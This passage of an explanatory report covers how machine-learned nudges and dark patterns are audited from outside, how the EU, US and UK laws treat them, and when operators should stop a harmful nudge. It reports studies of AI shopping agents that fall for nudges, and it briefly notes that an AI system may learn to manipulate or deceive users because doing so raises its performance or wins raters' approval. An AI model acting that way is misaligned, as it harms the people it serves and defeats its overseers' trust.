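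The forest's rule would show the messages to about 95% of customers. The researchers did not run this rule in the live shop. They estimated its results with data from the original experiment that they had kept out of training, using customers whose random assignment happened to match the rule. Compared with showing the messages to everybody, the rule would have reduced returns by a further 2.1% and raised profit by a further 2.6%. These additional gains are uncertain because they come from the 5% of customers who would not see the messages, only about 250 in each arm of the test data.

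The researchers trained the forest to raise the retailer's profit. Returns also fell, which may have benefited the environment, but the rule does not factor in whether customers were happy with what they kept. The researchers warn that companies could use the same technology to target vulnerable groups. A company would not need to collect sensitive personal details to do this. In this study, average household income in the customer's area was among the most useful predictors.

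The invented pension page shows how much the software's target matters. Suppose the software could tell the two groups apart and showed each group the page that enrolled the most of its members. Under-savers would get the pre-selected amount with the notice above the button, because 56% of them enrol on that page. Indebted workers would get the notice below the button, because 52% of them enrol there. The completion rate would rise to 54.4%, but the indebted workers, who need the advice about loans, would be the only group not to see it in time. The average gain would be £17.60 per visitor, better than the £10.40 from the software's current page but far below the £50 from the old one.

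If the software aimed at welfare instead, it would keep the notice above the button for everyone and pre-select an amount only for under-savers. The average gain would be £60.80, compared with £57.60 from showing everyone the pre-selected amount. If the software misclassified one in five people in each group, the average gain would fall to £58.00, only 40p more than without targeting. Targeting would also require the agency to find out which workers were in debt, and the figures leave out the resulting loss of privacy.

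## Auditing without the operator's help

The auditor of the pension page could read the agency's logs and experiment on a copy of its software. Regulators, researchers and journalists can often see only what the system shows the public. They can still learn a good deal if they distinguish three claims: that a suspicious design exists, that it changes what people do, and that it leaves them worse off.

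A screenshot of the pension page proves that the fee notice is below the button. Showing that this position raises enrolment requires comparing it with another version, and showing that the extra enrolments hurt workers requires knowing about their debts. Each method available to outsiders supports some of these claims better than others.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
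|---|---|---|---|
| Automated crawl | A list of web addresses and a rule for recognising suspicious designs | A count of pages with those designs | What other visitors see, or how anyone responds |
| Matched test accounts | Accounts that differ in one trait | Differences in what the system shows them | How real people with that trait behave |
| Donated data | Records that users agree to share | What real people saw | What people who did not volunteer saw |
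| Browser extension that alters pages | Volunteers, and a feature to add or remove | The feature's effect on their choices | Later harm, unless researchers follow the volunteers up |
| Complaint records | Reports from people who feel wronged | Leads, dates and descriptions of harm | How common the harm is, or harm that nobody noticed |

### Crawls and automatic detectors

In 2019, Mathur and colleagues examined 11,000 shopping websites with a crawler, a program that opens web pages and saves what it finds. As Dickinson (2026) recounts in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, they identified 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types, and 183 websites that engaged in deceptive practices. They also found 22 outside companies selling such designs ready-made. On 140 sites, a countdown timer ran out but the offer remained valid. A crawler can prove that a timer is false by waiting for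 it to run out and finding the offer still valid, but it can't check a claim that only three items are left without the shop's stock records.

The 183 sites are less than 2% of those crawled. Another study that Dickinson cites found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because the app study counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. Dickinson warns that a count based on such a broad definition cannot measure how many designs are unlawful. It also can't measure how many people the designs influenced.

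Newer tools use machine learning to recognise dark patterns. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) mentions an image-recognition model that classifies designs in mobile apps, and generative models that can correct some dark patterns by rewriting the code of fairly simple websites. Every detector misses some dark patterns and flags some innocent pages, and when dark patterns are rare, the wrong flags can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of pages with a dark pattern and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a crawl of 10,000 pages, 500 of which have a dark pattern, it flags 400 pages correctly and 475 wrongly. If half of the pages had a dark pattern, 94% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A tool that does very well on a balanced test set can therefore do badly on the open web. Auditors should check random samples of both flagged and unflagged pages by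 hand.

A detector trained on known tricks would probably fail to flag the pension page, because the page has no false timer and displays its fees. Comparing dated copies of the page would work better, because it would show that the notice had moved.

### Test accounts that differ in one trait

A simple crawl can't show what a personalised site shows its ordinary visitors, because the site also personalises what it shows the crawler, which usually has no history and an unusual internet address. A crawl of thousands of pages may only show how thousands of sites treat one atypical visitor.

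Matched test accounts address this by varying who the visitor appears to be. In the invented pension case, the agency doesn't record workers' debts, but its software could respond to a clue, such as whether a visitor arrived from a loan-comparison site. A journalist could test this as follows:

1. Set up 80 fresh browser profiles with the same device, location, language and settings.
2. Send 40 of them to the page from a loan-comparison site and 40 from a newspaper's site.
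3. Alternate the two kinds of visit, so that a change in the software during the day affects both groups equally.
4. Record where the fee notice appears, and leave before submitting the form.

Suppose the notice is below the button for 32 of the 40 profiles that arrive from the loan site and 20 of the 40 that arrive from the newspaper. Chance alone would produce a gap this large at most about 1% of the time. A difference between just one profile of each kind would prove little, because a bandit algorithm can show different pages to identical visitors. For the same reason, the journalist should also compare identical profiles to see how much the page varies among them.

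As with page features, changing one trait at a time can miss a rule that depends on a combination, such as one that moves the notice only for phone users who come from a loan site. New accounts also lack the years of behaviour that some systems use, and building a realistic history takes time. Even a perfect test shows only that the system treats two kinds of visitor differently, and the difference could be meant to help one of them.

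### What Twitter users saw and what they wanted

Researchers can study systems that rely on a long personal history by asking users to donate data, such as records of what a service showed them. Users may download an archive of their activity, send screenshots or install a browser extension that copies the page.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to audit Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, the extension collected the first ten tweets in the feed that Twitter's algorithm had ranked by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent looking. At the same moment, the researchers used Twitter's data service to get the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This chronological feed shows what people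 would see from the accounts they chose to follow without the ranking.

Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

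| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expresses | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| How readers feel about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether readers want such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Whether readers want such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked feed very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so it succeeded by that measure. Its tweets left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected Twitter's testing to favour tweets that increased happiness and reduced the other three emotions.

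Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. An operator who ranked by stated preferences instead of engagement would therefore show users less anger and hostility, but might also leave them less exposed to opposing views.

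The audit is good evidence of what the algorithm selected and weaker evidence of harm. It measured feelings at one point in time, straight after each tweet, and people normally scroll past tweets without rating them. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The audit's volunteers were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). The chronological feed is not a perfectly neutral comparison either, since the algorithm influences which accounts people follow.

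Outsiders would now find this design harder to repeat. Twitter withdrew free access to its data service for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Browser extensions can replace part of what researchers lost. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected both the ranked feed and the feed of followed accounts from the browsers of 715 Americans in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in each post, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values the participants said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values matched exactly, and −1 that they were reversed. The correlation was 0.30 for posts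 from followed accounts, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted.

Replies may explain the difference. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, perhaps because they were arguing. X's algorithm has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement include only 961 actions by 149 people. Their replication again found a mismatch for Democrats, but it found a very small match for Republicans, who had shown a slight mismatch in the main study.

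### Extensions that change the page

An extension can also alter a page before the volunteer sees it, which lets outsiders run an experiment without the operator's agreement. Guo's team built one that inserts dark patterns into live websites. The team made 123 insertions on 55 sites, then gave people and AI agents tasks that would expose them to these patterns. Most of the 29 human participants did not realise the researchers had added anything. People avoided pre-selected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided more obvious tricks, such as wording that shamed them for refusing, more than 85% of the time.

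An auditor of the pension page could instead remove a feature. The extension would move the fee notice back above the button for a random half of the volunteers and leave the page alone for the rest, who would have seen it that way anyway. In the invented case, the share of indebted workers who enrol should fall from 52% to 27%. About 61 indebted volunteers in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall of that size. A debt charity might be able to recruit them.

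Volunteers who know they are in a study may read more carefully than usual, so the experiment could understate the effect. A large study could also distort what the agency's software learns, because the extension changes only what appears on the screen and the software will still record each enrolment as a result of the page it sent.

This experiment would show that the notice's position changes behaviour. To find out whether the position leaves workers worse off, the researchers would need permission from all the volunteers in both groups, including those who did not enrol, to check their debts and missed payments a year later.

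### AI agents as stand-ins for people

AI agents are language models that can read a web page, click on it and fill in forms. An auditor might prefer them to volunteers, who are slow to recruit, because an agent can work through thousands of pages overnight. But the share of agents that fall for a design is a poor estimate of the share of people who do.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents through a simulated grocery shop adapted from an earlier experiment with people. The agents ran on six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each chose one product in each of six categories. With no nudge, they picked the target product about half the time.

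| Nudge towards the target product | Chose it, reasoning off | Chose it, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The shop pre-selects it | 92% | 86% |
| The shop indicates that other shoppers preferred it | 96% | 98% |

The agents responded more strongly than the people in the earlier experiment, and the results varied between models. More step-by-step reasoning made the agents less likely to accept a default but slightly more likely to follow the crowd. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default 84% of the time with reasoning off and 48% with high reasoning, so an auditor could make the same page look manipulative or harmless by changing the reasoning setting.

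In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products. Labels such as "best seller" shifted people's choices by 9.9 percentage points. The models' responses to labels, prices, ratings and order were often three to ten times as large as people's, or larger.

An experiment with older models suggests that an auditor can't correct for agents' overreaction to nudges by scaling all their results down by the same amount. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), players of a game chose between baskets of hidden prizes. When one basket was the default, people chose it 88% of the time. Three of the models always chose it, but two others were close to the human rate. When a suggestion appeared after players had already chosen, people took it 34% of the time, and two models took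 it only about 14% of the time.

Studies of dark patterns disagree about whether agents are more susceptible than people. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns worked on people in about a third of tasks and on agents in more than 70%. Guo and Wolfe's team found that people and five agents were vulnerable to much the same designs. Differences in the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The shopping agents in the study by Cherep, Ma and colleagues had no stated preferences in the main experiments, so a label gave them one of their few reasons to choose either product, while a definite instruction would have given them another.

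Web pages may also be adapting to AI agents. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. After the release of ChatGPT, the text of new listings became much more useful for predicting whether an AI agent would select the product, but its usefulness for predicting people's choices changed little or not at all. The data can't show whether sellers did this on purpose. If the trend continues, an auditor who relies on agents will increasingly find features that influence agents but not people. Agents are better suited to finding unusual pages, which the auditor can then test on people.

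### Complaint records

Complaints to regulators, charities and consumer groups can alert outsiders to harm that no test of a page would reveal, such as a worker falling behind on a loan after enrolling. The dates of complaints are particularly useful. Suppose complaints about the pension scheme's fees rise from 10 a month to 40 after the new page appears, while enrolment rises by 30%. The higher enrolment would account for only about 3 of the 30 extra complaints. The new page is a plausible cause of the rest, but a newspaper article that told existing members about the fees could also have caused them.

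Complaints are a poor measure of how common a harm is, so a low number is weak evidence that a page is safe. People can't complain about a notice they never knew existed, and those with the least time or confidence may not complain about anything.

### Access to platforms' own data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would not cover the pension agency's page. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of these services at about 25, including ChatGPT, which the EU recently added as a search engine.

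Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and likes. For internal data, they need a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers" and send the platform a request on their behalf. Internal data includes what individual users were exposed to and the results of tests on algorithms, according to a European Commission official cited in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données*. For a machine-learned nudge, test results could show which variants the company tried and how each one scored. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data so that researchers know what to ask for.

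*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, sets out some of the conditions for access. Applicants must show that the data are necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks in the EU, and must use them only for that research. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, democratic debate and children's mental health, so a researcher studying a shop's checkout page would have to connect it to one of them. Applicants must also be able to keep the data secure and be independent of commercial interests, so journalists at a commercial newspaper would probably struggle to qualify.

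The application portal for platforms' internal data opened at the end of October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data filed that day by a research team, two of whose members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions, including proof of independence and of data security. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. A Commission official told her that the process was improving. Anyone planning an audit in late 2026 is still better off recruiting volunteers and setting up test accounts than waiting for a platform's records.

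The largest services also publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits under the same law. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) cautions that these documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

Researchers who get internal data will have to check it, because it comes from the platform they are studying. The Commission official suggested comparing it with advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. Researchers could also compare it with data donated by volunteers. If the version of a page saved by a volunteer's browser extension differs from the one in the platform's records, there is an error in the records or in the researchers' own software, and they should resolve the discrepancy before using either source to estimate harm.

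## What the law counts as a harmful nudge

An auditor can choose a standard of harm, but regulators and courts have to apply the legal one. The main laws on manipulative design in the EU, the United States and Britain do not require proof that anyone meant to hurt people. They differ in how much harm must be proved, who has to prove it and whom they apply to.

| Law | Harm required | Who must prove what | Whom it binds |
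|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | A national authority must establish every condition | Suppliers and professional users of AI systems, including public bodies |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A distorted or impaired choice | The regulator must show that the design has this effect | Online platforms |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | A systemic risk, for example to users' health | The company must assess and reduce its own risks, and the European Commission must show that it failed to | The largest platforms and search engines |
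| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A likely change in an average consumer's decision | A consumer authority or claimant must show this | Traders |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Substantial injury (unfairness), or a misleading claim or omission that matters to the choice (deception) | The Federal Trade Commission must prove its case | Businesses |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | A likely change in an average consumer's decision | The competition authority or another enforcer must show this | Traders |

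### The EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. To show a breach, an authority must establish four things:

1. Someone supplied or used an AI system.
2. The system used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques had "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. This means that they appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to one they would not otherwise have made.
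4. That decision caused significant harm to them or to others, or was reasonably likely to.

The wording is awkward for machine-learned nudges, because "purposefully" suggests that somebody had a purpose, while a design can have an "effect" that nobody planned. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) deal with this by treating purpose as a property of the technique. A technique qualifies if it is designed to, or objectively aims to, influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Neither the supplier nor the operator has to intend harm, and the objective may be the system's alone.

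The Commission explicitly includes techniques that a system learns by itself in the ban. A system may learn to manipulate from training data with many examples of manipulation, or because the people who rate its answers approve of manipulative ones. It may also learn to deceive because deception improves its performance, which is similar to the unintended deception that Willis predicts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate, and notes that the final text is broader than the Commission's first proposal.

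The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the supplier has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. It makes similar allowances for a language model that sometimes invents facts, if the supplier has warned users, added safeguards and kept the model out of sensitive areas such as health. A bandit algorithm that moves a warning because the move raises its score is harder to excuse as incidental, since it chose the new position for its effect on behaviour.

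However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "purposefully" more strictly. An operator could then argue that its software was meant to increase enrolments, not to weaken anyone's judgement. That argument would be less useful against a charge of deception, which the Commission treats as a separate category, because misleading information that has the effect of deceiving people is enough.

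Significant harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However many people are affected, the effect on each must be significant. The harm need not have happened yet. Authorities also consider whether the supplier or operator could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what they did to prevent it.

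In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise without rest or water, and some could have heart attacks. The ban would cover this even if the supplier only wanted to make people healthier. It would not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. The Act therefore allows some manipulation that benefits people, which Susser suggests might still be wrong.

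Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. The authority must again show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. In the Commission's view, over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment can qualify as such situations, but loneliness cannot, because anyone may experience it. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to single out gullible users, who would probably have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

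An algorithm that accidentally treats poorer people worse does not automatically count as exploiting them. It may count if the operator knows that the algorithm unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, and does not correct it. An audit can therefore change an operator's legal position, because the operator then knows what its software is doing.

### Dark patterns and addictive design on platforms

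Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not require significant harm. But it does not apply to practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law, so it excludes many ordinary sales tricks.

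The Commission's cases on addictive design concern different duties, set out in Articles 34 and 35, which require the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks that their services create and take effective measures against them. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, February 2026) covers infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

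In July, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made similar findings about Meta. The Commission believes that Meta disregarded information about how long minors spend on its apps at night, and that users can easily dismiss its tools for limiting their time. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and base its recommendations less on engagement. The Commission's evidence included Meta's risk reports, internal data and documents, as well as published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction.

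Under these duties, the Commission has to prove only that Meta failed to assess or reduce a risk properly, which is easier than proving that Instagram made a particular teenager ill. A platform that measures only engagement has a weak defence, because failing to look for harm can itself be a breach.

In November 2026, the Commission turned to what TikTok's algorithm optimizes for. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows more and more videos about sadness or body image to users who watch them. Users can press a "not interested" button, but the algorithm gives priority to viewing time over these requests, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend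 videos and rely more on what users say they want. A senior official admitted that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model, as AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission reaches a decision. The Commission had not fined TikTok in this investigation by 6 November, according to the Romanian report *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății mintale a utilizatorilor*. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, 6% of which would be about $11 billion.

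### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments now have to agree on it. The Act would replace the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices would remain, alongside a longer list of practices that are always illegal.

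The additions target particular designs. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions false claims that a product is running out, wording that shames people for refusing, and defaults that consumers have to reject, such as pre-ticked boxes. The proposal would also stop companies from showing higher personalised prices to minors or vulnerable consumers. The summary lists no rule specifically on automated testing, so a shop whose software selected a pre-ticked box would presumably face the same rules as one whose designer added it.

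A list of banned designs is easy to enforce, because an inspector can recognise a pre-ticked box without measuring its effect. But software that cannot use a listed trick may find an unlisted one that is just as effective. Regulators would then have to use the general ban on unfair practices and show how the new design affects consumers' decisions.

The proposal is less strict about addictive design. Users would get the right to turn off features such as autoplay, but companies could leave them on by default. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* reports that several members of the European Parliament objected. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member, said that hiding an "off" switch in the settings leaves all the responsibility with users. Her group wants such features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them. Research on defaults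 supports her concern, having found that many people never change a setting even when doing so is easy.

### The United States and Britain

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Neither test depends on intent. A small loss to each of many people can be a substantial injury, whereas the EU's AI Act requires a significant effect on the individual.

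In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to settle a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over its Prime membership. The FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their informed consent and had made it hard to cancel. It cited internal messages and Amazon's own work on alternative designs, and alleged that managers had slowed or rejected clearer designs because they were bad for business. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing.

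Companies routinely produce this kind of evidence when they test their pages. If a company tries a clear page and a confusing one and keeps the confusing one, its records show how the design changed behaviour and that a better alternative existed. Logs from automated testing may contain thousands of such comparisons, though managers may not have read any of them.

The FTC also sued Amazon under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the important terms before they take a customer's billing details. Shortly before the settlement, the judge ruled that Amazon had violated this requirement. A seller can violate it without knowing it, but the FTC can obtain a civil penalty only if the seller knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the practice was illegal.

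US rules on cancelling subscriptions are still patchy. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule because the agency had skipped a required step. States also sue companies over addictive design. In September 2026, TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and to accept time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, so the court never decided whether its design was illegal.

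In Britain, new rules on unfair trading took effect in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Like the EU directive, they cover misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer decide differently about a purchase. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide that a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court.

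### The pension page under these laws

Most of these laws would probably not apply to the invented pension agency. Its page is not an online platform, and the FTC Act is aimed at businesses. Consumer rules in the EU and Britain bind traders, which a public agency may not be. But in 2013, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a German public health insurer counted as a trader when it gave its members misleading information about leaving. An agency that charges fees and competes with private pension schemes might count as one too.

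The AI Act is a better fit because it protects everyone, not only consumers. If the agency were in an EU country, its software would probably count as an AI system because it adapts the page to visitors' responses. The agency would be its user and the contractor its supplier. The authority would then need to identify a prohibited technique. The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to one thing to keep people from noticing another. The agency would reply that the page contains every fact about the fees. But EU courts have held in consumer cases that even accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it.

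There is good evidence that the page distorted behaviour. The software's two changes more than doubled enrolment among indebted workers, many of whom decided without seeing the advice about loans. Under the Commission's definition, an informed decision requires knowledge of the risks and benefits of each option.

Significant harm is the most doubtful part of the case. The additional indebted enrollees lose an average of £400 a year, which could make one worker miss loan payments but only annoy another. If 100,000 people used the page in a year, 10,800 more indebted workers would enrol than on the old page, and together they would lose about £4.3 million a year. That total cannot make up for individual losses that are too small to be significant. The agency could also argue that workers can withdraw. The authority would need the records of missed payments to show that some workers suffered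 serious financial harm.

Article 5(1)(b) would become more relevant if the software personalised the page and showed only indebted workers the version with the notice below the button. It would then be treating people differently because of their debts, or because of something closely correlated with debt, such as arriving from a loan-comparison site. The agency could say that it had not designed the software to do this, but that defence would be much weaker after an auditor had reported the pattern.

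A private pension company with an identical page would be easier to prosecute, because a consumer authority would only have to prove that the placement of the notice was likely to mislead an average consumer into enrolling. It would not have to prove significant harm. Workers therefore have less protection from a public agency than from a company, although they may trust the agency more.

The Brussels Times reports that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban pre-filled forms, which might include the company's pre-selected amount. Yet with the notice in its old place, pre-selection left the average visitor slightly better off, at least before counting any change in how much people save. Moving the notice did much more harm, but it does not resemble any of the listed tricks, so the authority would have to rely on the general rules about misleading consumers.

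### The dispute over rules based on effects

If these laws required intent, they would miss most machine-learned nudges. Proving intent is difficult even when people design the page. In *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää examined four of the most cited articles on the subject and found that all four describe designers as acting with malice but give little evidence of what they intended. Other studies report that designers sometimes create deceptive patterns because they lack skill, misjudge the consequences or are trying to help. The review also considers patterns that emerge from the technology without anyone intending them. California's privacy rules avoid the problem by defining a dark pattern by its effect on users' choices, "regardless of a business's intent".

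A rule based on effects could outlaw ordinary persuasion. Suppose a law banned every design that led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Any successful A/B test would then be evidence of an offence. The invented library's better reminder would break the law because it led five more readers in every hundred to renew their loans. Havinen and colleagues raise the related question of how to distinguish deceptive patterns from merely bad design if the definition ignores intent.

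Existing laws reduce this danger by requiring more than a change in behaviour. Under the AI Act, the authority must also show impaired judgement and significant harm. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it. It also says that advertising is not manipulative in itself. These distinctions are reasonable but vague, and Article 25 of the Digital Services Act relies on them more because it does not require proof of significant harm.

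The trial of sessions with an adviser could help show whether the pension page persuaded the extra indebted workers to enroll or relied on their ignorance. If they no longer enrolled after a session, the page had been relying on their ignorance. Regulators could ask operators for this comparison instead of arguing about what the designers intended.

Addictive design is harder to test this way, because someone who scrolls for two hours may know all the facts and still wish to stop. A popular feed and a compulsive one can produce the same viewing figures. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Commission's finding against Meta "contestable" and the finding itself largely strategic and symbolic. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that users given an easy way to limit their time used it and were later glad they had.

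Intent and knowledge can still matter when a regulator decides on the punishment, as they do for civil penalties in the United States. An operator whose software unexpectedly produced a harmful page would have to change the page and might owe refunds. An operator that had read the audit and kept the page would also face a penalty. Operators could avoid knowing about harm by never measuring it. The law can address this by holding them responsible for what they should have known, or by requiring them to look for harm, as the Digital Services Act does for the largest platforms.

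## Correcting, restricting or stopping the system

If an audit shows that a nudge harms people, the operator can correct the page, restrict what the software may do, or switch the software off. Each of these can also do harm, because a nudge that harms some people may help others, and the audit may be wrong. The operator needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to act.

### When to stop and when to keep testing

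The decision depends on how large the harm is, how certain the auditor is of it, how easily the operator could undo it and how many people it reaches. Let *p* be the probability that a feature is harmful, and *H* the harm it would then do before the next decision. Let *B* be the benefit that people would miss over the same period if the feature was harmless and the operator removed it. Removing the feature is better on average if

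*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

*H* is the loss per person multiplied by the number of people. It leaves out any loss the operator can put right later, but includes the cost of doing so.

The pension agency's auditor does not need this calculation for the fee notice, because the notice's position breaches a constraint, but an agency without that constraint would. With an amount pre-selected, moving the notice below the button costs the average visitor £47.20 a year. If the move were harmless and all 76 extra enrolments per 1,000 visitors came from under-savers who gain £300, it would be worth £22.80 per visitor. That agency should move the notice back once the chance of harm exceeds 22.80 / (22.80 + 47.20), or about 33%. If it could later undo half of the loss, the threshold would rise to about 49%.

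An average can excuse ruining a few people for the sake of small gains to many, so the auditor should repeat the calculation for each group at risk. Some cases can be settled more simply:

| What the auditor knows | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| The feature breaches a constraint written down before the audit | Stop at once, whatever the estimated gains |
| The harm would be severe or hard to undo, and the evidence is plausible but incomplete | Stop, then investigate without exposing more people |
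| The harm falls on a group that the operator can identify | Remove the feature for that group, and check that everyone else is better off with it |
| Any harm would be small, quick to appear and easy to undo | Keep testing, with a limit on the number of people and a date for the decision |

*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (2020) sets a stricter condition for continuing, which is that the expected result in every round must stay above a safety threshold, given the information available to the software so far. On a web page, the expected result for each new visitor would have to be acceptable, even if showing them a worse page would teach the operator something useful. The paper describes fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in another person's interests, as stricter still because it allows no learning at all.

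Stopping a nudge also has to be technically possible. Nallur and colleagues recommend building a system so that, if someone detects harm, it can still work without the nudge. For a web page, this means keeping the old design ready to use.

### False alarms and missed harms

A false alarm leads an operator to drop a harmless nudge, while a missed detection lets a harmful one continue. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, unless the operator collects more data.

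Spotify's rule for releasing changes to its music service shows how an operator can balance them. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule, which has four conditions:

1. At least one success measure, such as minutes of music played, clearly improves.
2. For every guardrail measure, the data show that any decline is smaller than a margin set in advance. One guardrail might be minutes of podcasts played.
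3. No measure clearly gets worse, including others such as the share of users whose app crashes.
4. Checks on the experiment itself, such as whether the two groups are the expected sizes, find no fault.

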